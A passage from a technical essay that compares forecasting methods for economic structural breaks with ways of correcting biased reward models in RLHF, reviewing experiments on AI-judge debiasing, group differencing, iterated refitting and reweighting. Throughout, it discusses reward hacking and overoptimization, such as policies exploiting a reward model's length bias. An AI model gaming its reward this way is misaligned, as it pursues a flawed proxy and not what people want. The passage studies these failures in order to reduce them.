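where B is the size of the AI judge's bias in the gradient, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variance in the human-label gradient that the AI labels cannot account for. This is the rule for a partial intercept correction, with the noise variance replaced by S and the number of past errors by n. Their algorithm adjusts a and b as training proceeds.

One experiment used a dataset of 80,000 comparisons to train reward models, with human labels for 5% and labels from weaker reward models for the rest. The table gives each method's accuracy on comparisons held out from training.

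| AI judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | Labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without a correction did harm once the judge was poor enough. Partial correction was best in every row. But the judge in the last row agrees with people half the time, which gives no information about their preferences, so its labels should not have raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Some of the advantage may come from a side effect, such as steadier updates, rather than better use of the labels.

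The method also worked for training a policy directly with DPO. A policy trained with partial correction and human labels for 5% of the comparisons ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 68% for a policy trained on human labels alone, with six times as many. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar reduction in human labels for image generators. Its correction helped most when the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences.

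All these corrections assume that the labeled cases resemble the cases to be corrected, which stops being true as the policy moves. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, allow for this by weighting the residuals. To estimate how often people would prefer a policy π to the reference policy π₀, they start from the AI judge's estimate and subtract the average of

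(AI label − human label) · [π(y₁) / π_h(y₁)] · [π₀(y₂) / π_h(y₂)]

over the human-labeled pairs, where π_h is the policy that wrote the responses in those pairs. The correction therefore changes with the policy during training. They prove that with enough data no other regular estimator has a lower variance for a fixed policy, if certain conditions hold, but they do not extend this claim to learning a policy. In their experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected methods came close to training on clean labels for every pair, although some of the clean labels came from a model standing in for people.

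The weights can become very large. In the earlier citation example, where invented citations appear in 1% of the old responses and half of the new ones, each labeled response with an invented citation has a weight of 50. About ten of 1,000 labeled responses would have one, and those ten would carry half of the total weight in the correction. If the labeled responses contain no invented citations, weighting cannot reveal the error.

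Labeling the current policy's own answers avoids the problem. Frankel and colleagues did this when they trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO. At every step, a reward model scored all of the policy's new answers, and a trusted check also scored the answers to a small share of the prompts. The algorithm computed advantages separately for each source of scores before combining the gradients, so any constant error in the reward model canceled. With trusted scores for 5% of the prompts, the trained model solved 72.1% of the test problems, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with full correction. The trusted check was a program that compared each answer with the known solution, so labeling new answers took almost no effort. For open-ended answers, people would have to do the labeling throughout training.

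## Differencing over time and comparing responses within a group

An intercept correction leaves the old long-run mean in a forecasting model and offsets the resulting error. Forecasters can also remove the mean from the forecast by modeling changes in the data from one period to the next.

### Copying the last change

The simplest rule of this kind is the double-differenced device, which forecasts that a variable will change next period by as much as it changed last period:

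forecast of Δx(t) = Δx(t−1).

The forecasting rule has no parameters to estimate. It assumes that a series will change by the same amount next period as it did last period. Clements and Hendry point out that this is right on average for most economic series, because few of them keep accelerating.

In the earlier example, the long-run mean moves from 10 to 20 and α is −0.5. On average, x then rises by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 in the first four periods. The device forecasts no rise on average in the first period, because x had not been changing before it. After that, it forecasts that each rise will equal the previous one, so in the second period it forecasts 5 when the outcome is 2.5. Its average errors after the first period are −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625, while the fixed model is wrong by 5 every time.

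The device recovers because the economy itself produced the last change. Once the mean has moved to μ₁, that change is

Δx(t−1) = α · [x(t−2) − μ₁] + z(t−1) + ε(t−1),

where z stands for every influence that the forecaster's model leaves out. A forecaster who copies the change therefore uses the new mean and the missing influences without knowing what they are. If α has changed too, the last change reflects its new value.

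But the device ignores the fact that x slows down as it approaches its new mean. The differenced equilibrium-correction model, which Hendry proposed, allows for this. The forecaster estimates the usual model, then subtracts last period's equation from this period's. The mean μ is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves

forecast of Δx(t) = Δx(t−1) + α · Δx(t−1) = (1 + α) · Δx(t−1).

With α = −0.5, each forecast change is half the previous change, which is correct on average from the second period on. If the true α changes when the mean does, some bias remains, but it shrinks as x settles.

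Keeping the estimated slope makes a large difference to longer forecasts. One period after the shift, x has risen from 10 to 15. The double-differenced device adds another 5 every period, so its forecast for ten periods later is 65. The differenced model adds 2.5, then 1.25, and approaches 20, the correct value. The fixed model predicts a return to 10.

Clements and Hendry use the term "robust forecasting devices" for rules that recover in this way, but they concede that the double-differenced device tracks events after they happen rather than forecasting them.

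### What the recovery costs

A forecaster who repeats the last change also repeats its noise. In normal times the differenced model's error is ε(t) − ε(t−1), which has variance 2 if the noise has variance 1. The double-differenced device also leaves out reversion to the mean, and its error variance in this example is 3.33.

Averaging over several periods reduces the noise. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, describe a family of smoothed devices:

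forecast of Δx(t) = average of the last r changes + α · [x(t−1) − average of the m values before it].

Setting r and m to 1 gives the differenced model. If both averages cover the whole sample, the result is close to the fixed model. The table shows the average errors after the shift in the example and the error variance without a shift.

| Method | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 | T+4 | Variance without a shift |
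|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Double-differenced device | 5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −0.625 | 3.33 |
| Differenced model | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Smoothed, r = m = 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The differenced model's figures match those for adding back the last error, and Castle and colleagues show that the two methods are identical one period ahead. When r equals m, the smoothed device gives the same forecast as adding the average of the last m errors, so its variance is 1 + 1/m. Like an intercept correction, differencing therefore improves the forecast only when the bias from the shift is large relative to the noise.

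Like the intercept correction, differencing does badly when the data are wrong. In the earlier example, where the statistical office records the latest figure 4 points too high, the differenced model's next forecast is 6 points too high and the double-differenced device's is 8 points too high.

An older method, the exponentially weighted moving average, handles such mistakes better. It takes the latest figure and subtracts a share of the latest forecast error. With a share of one half, a figure that is 4 points too high makes the next forecast only 2 points too high. But after a real shift, the forecast moves only halfway to the new level in the first period.

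The extra noise matters less when the original model is poor. Suppose it omits a variable that adds 3 to the error variance, on top of 1 from noise. With the right α, the fixed model's error variance is 4. If the omitted variable changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one period and the next, its changes have a variance of only 0.6. The differenced model's error variance is then 0.6 + 2 = 2.6, so differencing improves the forecasts even without a location shift. If the omitted variable has no correlation over time, differencing doubles the error variance to 8.

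This helps explain why simple extrapolation often beat econometric models in forecasting competitions. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that several of these transformations turn an equilibrium-correction model into a naive rule that is often hard to beat.

### British money after 1984

Hendry tested these methods on British M1 after the Banking Act of 1984. He forecast inflation-adjusted M1 growth one quarter ahead for 20 quarters, starting in the third quarter of 1984.

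The model that used only the market interest rate predicted a large fall during the fastest rise on record, and hardly any of the outcomes were within its error bands. Differencing this model removed the systematic underprediction but widened the error bands. Replacing its growth term with average growth over the last four quarters also worked at first, but the forecasts drifted away from the outcomes near the end, when people had finished moving their money and growth was returning to normal.

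The intercept correction did worse than either, which is surprising because differencing is itself a form of intercept correction. The likely reason is that Hendry estimated his correction from several quarters of data instead of just using the latest error. Its forecasts therefore begin only in 1986.

The model that used the right interest rate, which is the gap between the market rate and the rate on current accounts, had forecast errors with a mean of 0.9 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1.19, giving a root mean squared error of about 1.5. The double-differenced device had almost no bias, at −0.01, but its root mean squared error was 2.25. Forecasting growth as its average over the last four quarters reduced this to 1.8. The comparison favors the model, because its forecasts used some figures from the quarter it was forecasting.

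Forecasters can't be sure they have the right model, so Hendry also applied the repairs to the model that had not failed. Differencing it did little harm beyond widening the error bands. Adding recent average growth made its forecasts poor, because the interest rate already accounted for the faster growth, so the correction counted it twice.

The right model kept working because of what econometricians call co-breaking. Several variables shift, but some combination of them does not. If x₁ shifts by s₁ and x₂ by s₂, the combination a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ keeps its old mean when

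a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = 0.

Here people held more money, the cost of holding it fell, and the combination of the two in the money equation did not change.

In the wider system of four equations, which also forecast spending, inflation and the interest rate gap, the break moved to the equation for the interest rate gap, so Hendry needed an intercept correction only there. With that correction, the root mean squared error for the gap was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the four-quarter average, and the forecasts of money also became more precise.

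### Recession and pandemic

Later evidence shows how much the value of differencing depends on whether a shift occurs. Castle and colleagues forecast annual growth in British GDP each quarter from 2008 to mid-2011, and the unemployment rate each year from 2009 to 2014. One of their models was a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

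| Method | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| The same model, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Double-differenced device | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Smoothed, r = m = 2 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Smoothed, r = m = 4 | 1.80 | 1.03 |

When GDP growth collapsed in 2008, differencing cut the model's error almost in half. Smoothing had helped with M1, but it made the GDP forecasts less accurate because the averages lagged behind a fast-moving recession. Unemployment had no comparable shift, and the undifferenced model forecast it best, though this comparison covers only six annual forecasts. For 1944 to 1949, when unemployment did shift, the double-differenced device and a forecast of no change were the most accurate.

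Castle, Doornik and Hendry began publishing forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths in March 2020, and discuss them in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021). Their method averages three forecasts: one from recent growth, one from a simple autoregression that switches to differences when the data are very persistent, and one from a reduced trend with an intercept correction. The results therefore test robust forecasting in general rather than differencing alone.

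The forecasts recovered quickly. Those for total deaths in Italy made with data up to 5 March were much too low within two days, but one more day of data brought the next set close to the actual path. For total deaths in Britain seven days ahead, the average error across only 18 forecasts was 4.1%, against 6.8% for the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which used a partly epidemiological model. In a comparison with the Los Alamos National Laboratory covering 51 forecasts, the seven-day errors were almost equal, at 1.0% and 1.1%.

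Castle, Doornik and Hendry also built an econometric model of British unemployment, which fitted the data well through the financial crisis. In spring 2020 it predicted a steep rise that did not happen. Output in April was 28% lower than a year earlier, but the government was paying 80% of furloughed workers' wages, so they did not become unemployed. The link between output and unemployment had broken when output was very far from its usual range, which is when a slope break causes the largest errors. The failed forecasts were still useful as an estimate of what unemployment might have been without the furlough scheme. Extrapolation could not have provided that estimate, because it does not model why unemployment rises.

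The pandemic also produced evidence against simple forecasting methods. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares forecasts of economic growth from 2020 to 2022. The persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, fell to the bottom of the rankings. Chronos and Moirai, two large neural networks pretrained on many other time series, were the most resilient.

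The shape of the shock probably explains part of this, because persistence and double-differenced forecasts suit shifts that last. If growth drops by 10 points for one period and then returns to normal, a persistence forecast is 10 points too high and then 10 points too low. The double-differenced device does worse: its forecast is 10 points too high, then 20 too low, then 10 too high.

### Checkpoints as periods

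A developer could apply the double-differenced device to a reward model by treating checkpoints of the policy as periods and forecasting that the next gain in true reward will equal the last one. In the earlier example with quality and length, where λ is the strength of training, the developer would save a checkpoint each time λ rises by 2.

| Step in λ | Gain in score | Gain in true reward | Forecast from the last true gain |
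|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | 3 | none |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

The reward model overstates the gain by 1 at first and by 7 at the end, while the device overstates it by 2 every time. That is a clear improvement, but the error doesn't fade as it did in the economic example, where the mean moved once and x settled at a new level. Training keeps moving the policy, and each gain is smaller than the last, so the device's basic assumption that changes don't accelerate is false. At λ = 4, where true reward peaks, the device still forecasts a gain of 1, so a developer who relied on it would train one step too long.

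Shorter steps reduce the error. If the developer saves a checkpoint each time λ rises by 1, the error per step falls from 2 to 0.5, but twice as many checkpoints need human judgments.

The developer needs new human comparisons to measure each gain. Even a perfect forecast of the next gain would only help the developer decide whether to continue training, not which responses to favor.

### Differences between responses

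Policy training already uses another kind of differencing, across responses instead of over time. Suppose the score of response i to a prompt is

r(i) = r\*(i) + c + b(i),

where r\*(i) is its true reward, c an error common to all responses to the prompt, and b(i) an error specific to that response. RLOO and GRPO subtract an average of the scores in the group. With the group average, the result is

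[r\*(i) − average r\*] + [b(i) − average b].

The error c is the same for every response in the group, so it cancels when their scores are compared, and the developer needs no new labels to remove it. A pairwise reward also cancels c, because it depends on the difference between two responses' scores.

This subtraction also adds noise, by the same formula. If each score has an independent error with a variance of 1, comparing it with the average of m other responses gives an error variance of 1 + 1/m, which is 2 for a pair and 1.25 for a group of five. A smoothed forecasting device lowers noise but recovers more slowly. A larger group lowers noise without that delay, because the reward model scores all the responses at once.

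However, the two kinds of differencing use different information. The last change in an economy is an observation of the process the forecaster wants to predict, so it includes influences the model omits. Both scores in a pair come from the same reward model, so their difference contains no new evidence about true reward. Any error the reward model makes about one response but not the other remains in the difference.

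For example, suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt 5 points too high and also adds 0.01 points per word.

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Common error | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Words | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| Length bonus | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Score | 10 | 11 | −1 |

The common error disappears from the difference, but the length bias does not. Response A is better by one point and loses by one point, so training makes the worse answer more likely. If both answers had 400 words, A would score 12 and B 11, and the comparison would be right. In general,

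r(A) − r(B) = r\*(A) − r\*(B) + 0.01 · [words in A − words in B],

so the bias survives whenever the lengths differ, and it reverses the order when the better answer is shorter by more than 100 words for each point of its lead.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can amplify a small bias. Suppose four answers are equally good but differ slightly in length, and score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 would get the same advantages. When the true differences within a group are small, a length bonus of a few hundredths of a point pushes the policy as hard as a real difference of several points.

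How much of the length bias cancels also depends on which answers are compared. If the current policy writes 600 words and the reference policy 300, this reward model scores the current policy's answer 3 points higher than an equally good reference answer and predicts that it will win 95% of such comparisons. Comparing the current policy's answers with one another removes that shared bonus and leaves only the bias from differences in length among them.

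### Reward differences and co-breaking

Subtracting one score from another is an attempt at co-breaking with weights of 1 and −1. It succeeds if the reward model's errors shift both scores by the same amount. A length bonus shifts them by different amounts unless the answers are equally long, so those weights no longer cancel it. The combination that does is

r(A) − r(B) − 0.01 · [words in A − words in B].

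Adding length to the comparison, as the length calibration of Huang, Qiu and colleagues does, is like adding the interest rate on current accounts to the M1 model. Both repairs add the variable that caused the shift.

The M1 repair had an advantage that a reward model may lack. Its coefficients from before 1984 still held afterwards, whereas a reward model's length bias can change as the policy moves. In the example with quality and length, the reward model values each unit of length at one point, while the true value of length is l − 0.25 · l². For two answers of equal quality with lengths l and l′, the error in the score difference is

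0.25 · (l − l′) · (l + l′).

The second bracket grows as answers get longer. When two answers have lengths of 1 and 0, the reward model overstates the longer one's lead by 0.25. When their lengths are 5 and 4, the difference in length is the same, but the overstatement is 2.25 and the longer answer is now the worse one. A length correction that was exactly right for the first pair would remove only a ninth of the error in the second.

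## Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

A fixed correction goes out of date as the policy moves, so developers may need to refit the reward model during training. Economists likewise re-estimate their models after a break, and they have worked out when keeping data from before the break improves forecasts.

### How much old data to keep

An economist who re-estimates a model every period can keep all past observations (an expanding window), keep only the most recent ones (a rolling window), or keep them all but give older ones less weight. If each observation counts 5% less than the one after it, an observation from 14 periods ago counts about half as much as the latest.

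Suppose a series averaged 10 for 100 periods and has averaged 20 for the 20 periods since. An expanding window gives an estimated mean of 11.7, a 40-period rolling window gives 15, and a 20-period rolling window gives 20. The shortest window has no bias, but its estimate is the noisiest because it averages the fewest observations.

The usual advice is to use only data from after the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. In their simplest case, an economist predicts y from a single variable x, and the slope changes by Δ at the break. Both x and the noise are normally distributed with a mean of zero. With n₁ observations from before the break and n in total, the mean squared forecast error is

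σ² + ω²Δ² · n₁(n₁ + 2) / [n(n + 2)] + σ² / (n − 2),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ω² the variance of x. The middle term is the harm done by old data, and the last term is estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows. With both variances equal to 1 and 20 observations since the break, the formula gives these errors.

| Old observations kept | Slope changed by 0.2 | Slope changed by 0.5 |
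|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.056 | 1.056 |
| 20 | 1.037 | 1.092 |
| 80 | 1.036 | 1.171 |

Keeping old data helps after the small change and hurts after the large one. Old data are more valuable soon after a break, when new data are scarce. With only five new observations, adding 20 old ones cuts the error from 1.33 to 1.21, even when the slope has changed by 0.5.

Economists rarely know when a break happened or how large it was, so Pesaran and Timmermann simulated economies in which the forecaster had to estimate both. In five of their eight experiments, slopes changed while the long-run means stayed fixed. Estimating the date of the break and dropping all earlier data worked well when the change was large, but the estimated dates were poor when it was small. For one small break in period 25 of 100, the average estimate was period 16, and the best forecasts came from averaging over many estimation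 windows. Calculating the ideal window from the estimated date and size of the break usually did slightly worse than dropping all data before the estimated date, because both estimates were too inaccurate.

Old data mislead an economist because the economy has changed. But if people's preferences stay the same, old comparisons of answers remain correct. They mislead only a reward model that can't fit old and new answers at once, such as the straight-line model in the example with quality and length. When the policy's mean length is 2, a line fitted to its current answers has the correct slope on length of 0. A line fitted to equal numbers of current and reference answers has a slope of 0.5, so it still rewards extra length. A reward model with a squared term could fit both sets, and the old comparisons would only make it more precise.

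### Fresh labels in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this choice of data in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. The researchers then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy. One version used only the latest labels, like a rolling window, and another used all labels so far, like an expanding window. A third used a sample from all rounds, with as many labels as a single round.

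The first-round policy collapsed when its KL divergence passed about 200, and its gold score became negative. After four rounds, all three versions kept positive scores at that KL divergence. Using all the labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so using all the labels probably worked best because it provided four times as much data by the last round. The gold model's preferences also never changed, so its old labels remained correct.

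Unlike an economist's rounds, each round also restarted training from the reference policy. The policy's early responses therefore resembled those in the first batch of labels, so the old labels were useful again. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, using the fixed-size sample, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's once the policy had moved far from the most recently labeled answers. With more rounds, the policy would move less between refits, but each round requires another reward model and another training run.

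### Fresh labels after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a much faster cycle on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Their rater was a simulator built from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses in a pair and chose one at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy. The main training methods differed in when they updated the policy and the reward model.

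| Version | Who wrote the compared responses | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Fitted once |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Refitted from scratch to all labels so far |
| Online | Current policy | Adjusted after every 64 labels |

Periodic training uses an expanding window. Online training is closer to a sample weighted toward recent data, because each batch adjusts the existing reward model and later batches gradually override the effect of earlier ones.

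A fourth version also chose which responses to compare. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. The policy generated 16 responses to every prompt, and the algorithm sent the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. For example, one prompt was to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no information, so the algorithm selected "positive" and "Neutral." instead.

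The algorithm measures disagreement about the probability that one response wins. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change that probability, so the algorithm uses its labels to check for ranking errors and none to check for errors in the overall level of the scores. Economists have no equivalent, because they can't make an economy produce the observations that would help them most.

Training with these uncertainty-guided queries matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. All the alternatives also did much better than offline training, even though Asghari and colleagues kept the offline run's best checkpoint so that training too long would not count against it. The gain does not come from fresh labels alone, because the online versions also trained the policy mainly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline version used random pairs.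 As in the gold-model experiments, the simulator that supplied the labels also evaluated the final policies.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. It extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment, using the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. For the gain to grow from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be roughly 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70. The tenfold gain is a measurement, but the larger figure depends heavily on how the curves continue.

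### A constant that prevented collapse

With earlier online algorithms, the policy improved for a while and then became much worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate reduced the damage but also limited the final performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

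Suppose the reward model gives response y a probability p of beating response y′. The algorithm multiplies the gradient for y by p − ½ + ε. It also uses the pair in the opposite order, so it multiplies the gradient for y′ by ½ − p + ε. Apart from a KL penalty, the two updates add up to

(p − ½) · [∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′)] + ε · [∇ log π(y) + ∇ log π(y′)].

If p is 0.52 and ε is 0.05, the signals are 0.07 and 0.03 instead of 0.02 and −0.02. The better response is still reinforced more, but both become more likely. If p is 0.9, the signals are 0.45 and −0.35, and adding ε makes little difference.

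In theory, the nudge should have no effect on average. If y and y′ are random draws from the policy, the second bracket averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. But in this experiment, the algorithm sampled each token (a word or part of a word) from only the five that were most likely under the policy. Because every sampled response uses only those tokens, a positive constant raises their combined probability and lowers that of all other tokens. This would work against any drift toward tokens that make no sense.

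The selection of pairs could also matter. Most of the updates used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, so the nudge made both extremes more likely relative to the responses in between. That would help keep the policy's answers varied, and without variety the reward model has few differences to reward. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and rescales it according to recent gradients, so a term that averages zero in the gradient may not average zero in the change to the policy.

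These explanations follow from the algorithm's design, but Asghari and colleagues do not test them. The nudge prevented the collapse without changing the reward model's scores. An out-of-date reward model was probably not the only cause, so refitting it more often might not have been enough.

### Reweighting labels the developer already has

Ackermann and colleagues, who argued that a reward model fitted to the reference policy is inconsistent for later ones, refit it without collecting new labels. They reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The new reward model minimizes the average over the old pairs of

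w · [−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))],

where the weight is

w = [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] · [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)].

Each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. People's choice between the two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so the weight needs no factor for that choice. With unlimited data, fitting with these weights gives the best reward model of its kind for the current policy.

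With limited data, the weights soon become extreme. In the length example, length is normally distributed with a variance of 1. If we look at length alone, 100,000 reweighted comparisons carry about as much information as 13,500 new ones when the mean has moved from 0 to 1, and about as much as 34 when it has reached 2. Almost all the weight then falls on the few pairs in which both answers were long.

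Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, η. In their language model experiments, they set η to 0.001. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model, changed the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, and reset the model that PPO trains to supply its baseline. They measured how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer from the dataset.

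| Starting model and task | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the other rows each report one run. The gains are large for summaries and modest for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, two refits raised the win rate for summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

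Policies ended up better when the reward model was refitted every 100,000 samples than when it was refitted every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO's extra model is inaccurate for some time after each reset. The DeepMind algorithm has no such model, which may be one reason it could adjust the reward model after every batch.

### What the weights contribute

The method changes several things at once. One experiment tried to separate their effects, using Pythia 1B and a single run of each version.

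| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Reset PPO's extra model | 60.0% |
| Move the KL reference point, keep the old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference point, which does not change the reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs in the main experiment, where the standard deviation was 2.7 points for ordinary training and 1.7 for the full method.

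The weights may account for little of even those 4.2 points. If the policy has made one pair of responses e¹⁰⁰ times less likely and left another unchanged, raising the weights to the power 0.001 gives the first pair a weight of 0.90 and the second a weight of 1. The refitted reward model is therefore trained on almost the same data as the original. In the length example, the flattened weights are exactly the weights for a policy that has moved η times as far. At a mean length of 2, they would reduce the slope on length from 1 to 0.999, although the correct slope is 0.

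Ackermann and colleagues also tried larger values of η with one refit. The win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. At 0.03, the less likely pair above would have a weight of only 0.05. If correct weighting caused the improvement, the win rate should vary with η in some regular way, but these figures show no trend.

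The refit could instead help because a second reward model trained on the same comparisons is likely to make some different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes would no longer be rewarded for them. Refitting with equal weights would test this, but the experiment did not include that comparison. The weights clearly worked in the small two-dimensional example, where Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten them. For language models, the evidence supports the whole procedure much better than it supports the weighting.

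Moving the KL reference point loosens the penalty, because the policy can move further in total. This can't fully explain the benefit, since ordinary training with a weaker penalty never matched the full method. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues offer another explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They found that moving the reference point leads training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect its average score, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

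The argument assumes that true reward changes smoothly, so two very similar answers must be about equally good. If the reward model gives them very different scores, at least one score is wrong. A policy at a sharp peak in the score will produce many more such pairs than one in a flat region. The proof applies to continuous actions rather than text, and covers only errors that make the score change abruptly. In the length example, the score rises steadily with length, so the worst errors occur without any sharp peak.

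### Using the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues' real-time aligned reward model also needs no new human labels. It uses the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. In their tests, responses with similar hidden states in the policy's deeper layers tended to have the same preference label and similar reward scores. They concluded that hidden states contain information about quality that an ordinary reward model misses.

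The reward model first encodes the response as a vector, as usual. A small added network then compares this vector with the policy's hidden states and extracts the relevant information into a second vector. The final score is computed from a weighted mix of the two. The original vector has all the weight at the start of training, and its share falls as training proceeds.

After each policy update, the method refits the added network and the last layer of the reward model, leaving the rest frozen. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term encourages one response in each group to stand out from the others. Both terms use the reward model's own scores in place of human choices.

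Huang and colleagues compared this with RLOO, which uses a frozen reward model, and with a version that refits only the last layer to the same kind of labels. The chat results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Qwen 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 26.0% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Refitted to its own labels | 27.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| The same, with hidden states | 31.2% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

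Refitting a reward model to its own labels slightly improved chat answers but made summaries worse. Most of the gain came from the hidden states, and it depended on the information in them. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the Llama model's win rate fell to 26.4%, lower than with the frozen reward model. The full method also made chat answers somewhat shorter, so extra length doesn't explain the higher win rates.

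A reward model can improve by learning from its own judgments if its mistakes are unrelated to the policy's hidden states. Suppose it orders 72% of pairs correctly. Hidden states that go with good answers will then appear more often in the answers it prefers than in those it rejects. A model that learns this pattern can become more accurate than its training labels, because the mistakes average out. On held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

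Systematic mistakes don't average out. If the reward model overrates long answers, the longest response to a prompt will often be labeled "preferred", and the hidden states probably encode response length. Refitting would then strengthen the bias. The accuracy test can't rule this out, because it used an existing set of answers rather than the trained policy's own.

The hidden states also change whenever the policy does. A pattern that identifies good answers early in training may mean something else later, which an economist would call a slope break. Refitting at every step may keep up with these changes, but only as far as the reward model's own labels are right. Results from a different automatic labeling method show the risk. Ackermann and colleagues grouped a policy's answers by meaning and treated those in the largest group as preferred. For Pythia 1B summaries, this method reached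 a win rate of 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

### Costs and limits of each method

The experiments used different models, tasks and judges, so their win rates can't rank the methods. Their costs are easier to compare.

| Method | New labels | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels in rounds | 1,000 per round | A new reward model and policy run each round |
| Fresh labels online | Under 20,000 in total to match 200,000 offline | Small updates after every 64 labels, and 16 responses per prompt |
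| Reweighted old labels | None | 52 minutes per refit, in a run of about 11 hours |
| Policy's hidden states | None | A small network to update at every step |

However, reweighting starts with a large set of labels. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labeled pairs, all from the reference policy. With fewer pairs, their method still did better than ordinary PPO, but worse than it did with the full set.

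If the policy has begun to write a kind of answer that is missing from the old data, fresh labels are the only dependable remedy. Reweighting cannot help because the data contain no such answers to weight more heavily, and a reward model trained on its own scores may reinforce its mistake. If the old data contain some such answers, reweighting can correct the reward model in principle, but strong weights leave few useful comparisons and flattened weights change little. Using the policy's hidden states is most promising when the reward model's mistakes are scattered and the hidden states contain information that the reward model lacks. A developer also needs access to those states, which may be difficult to get when the policy and reward model run on separate systems.

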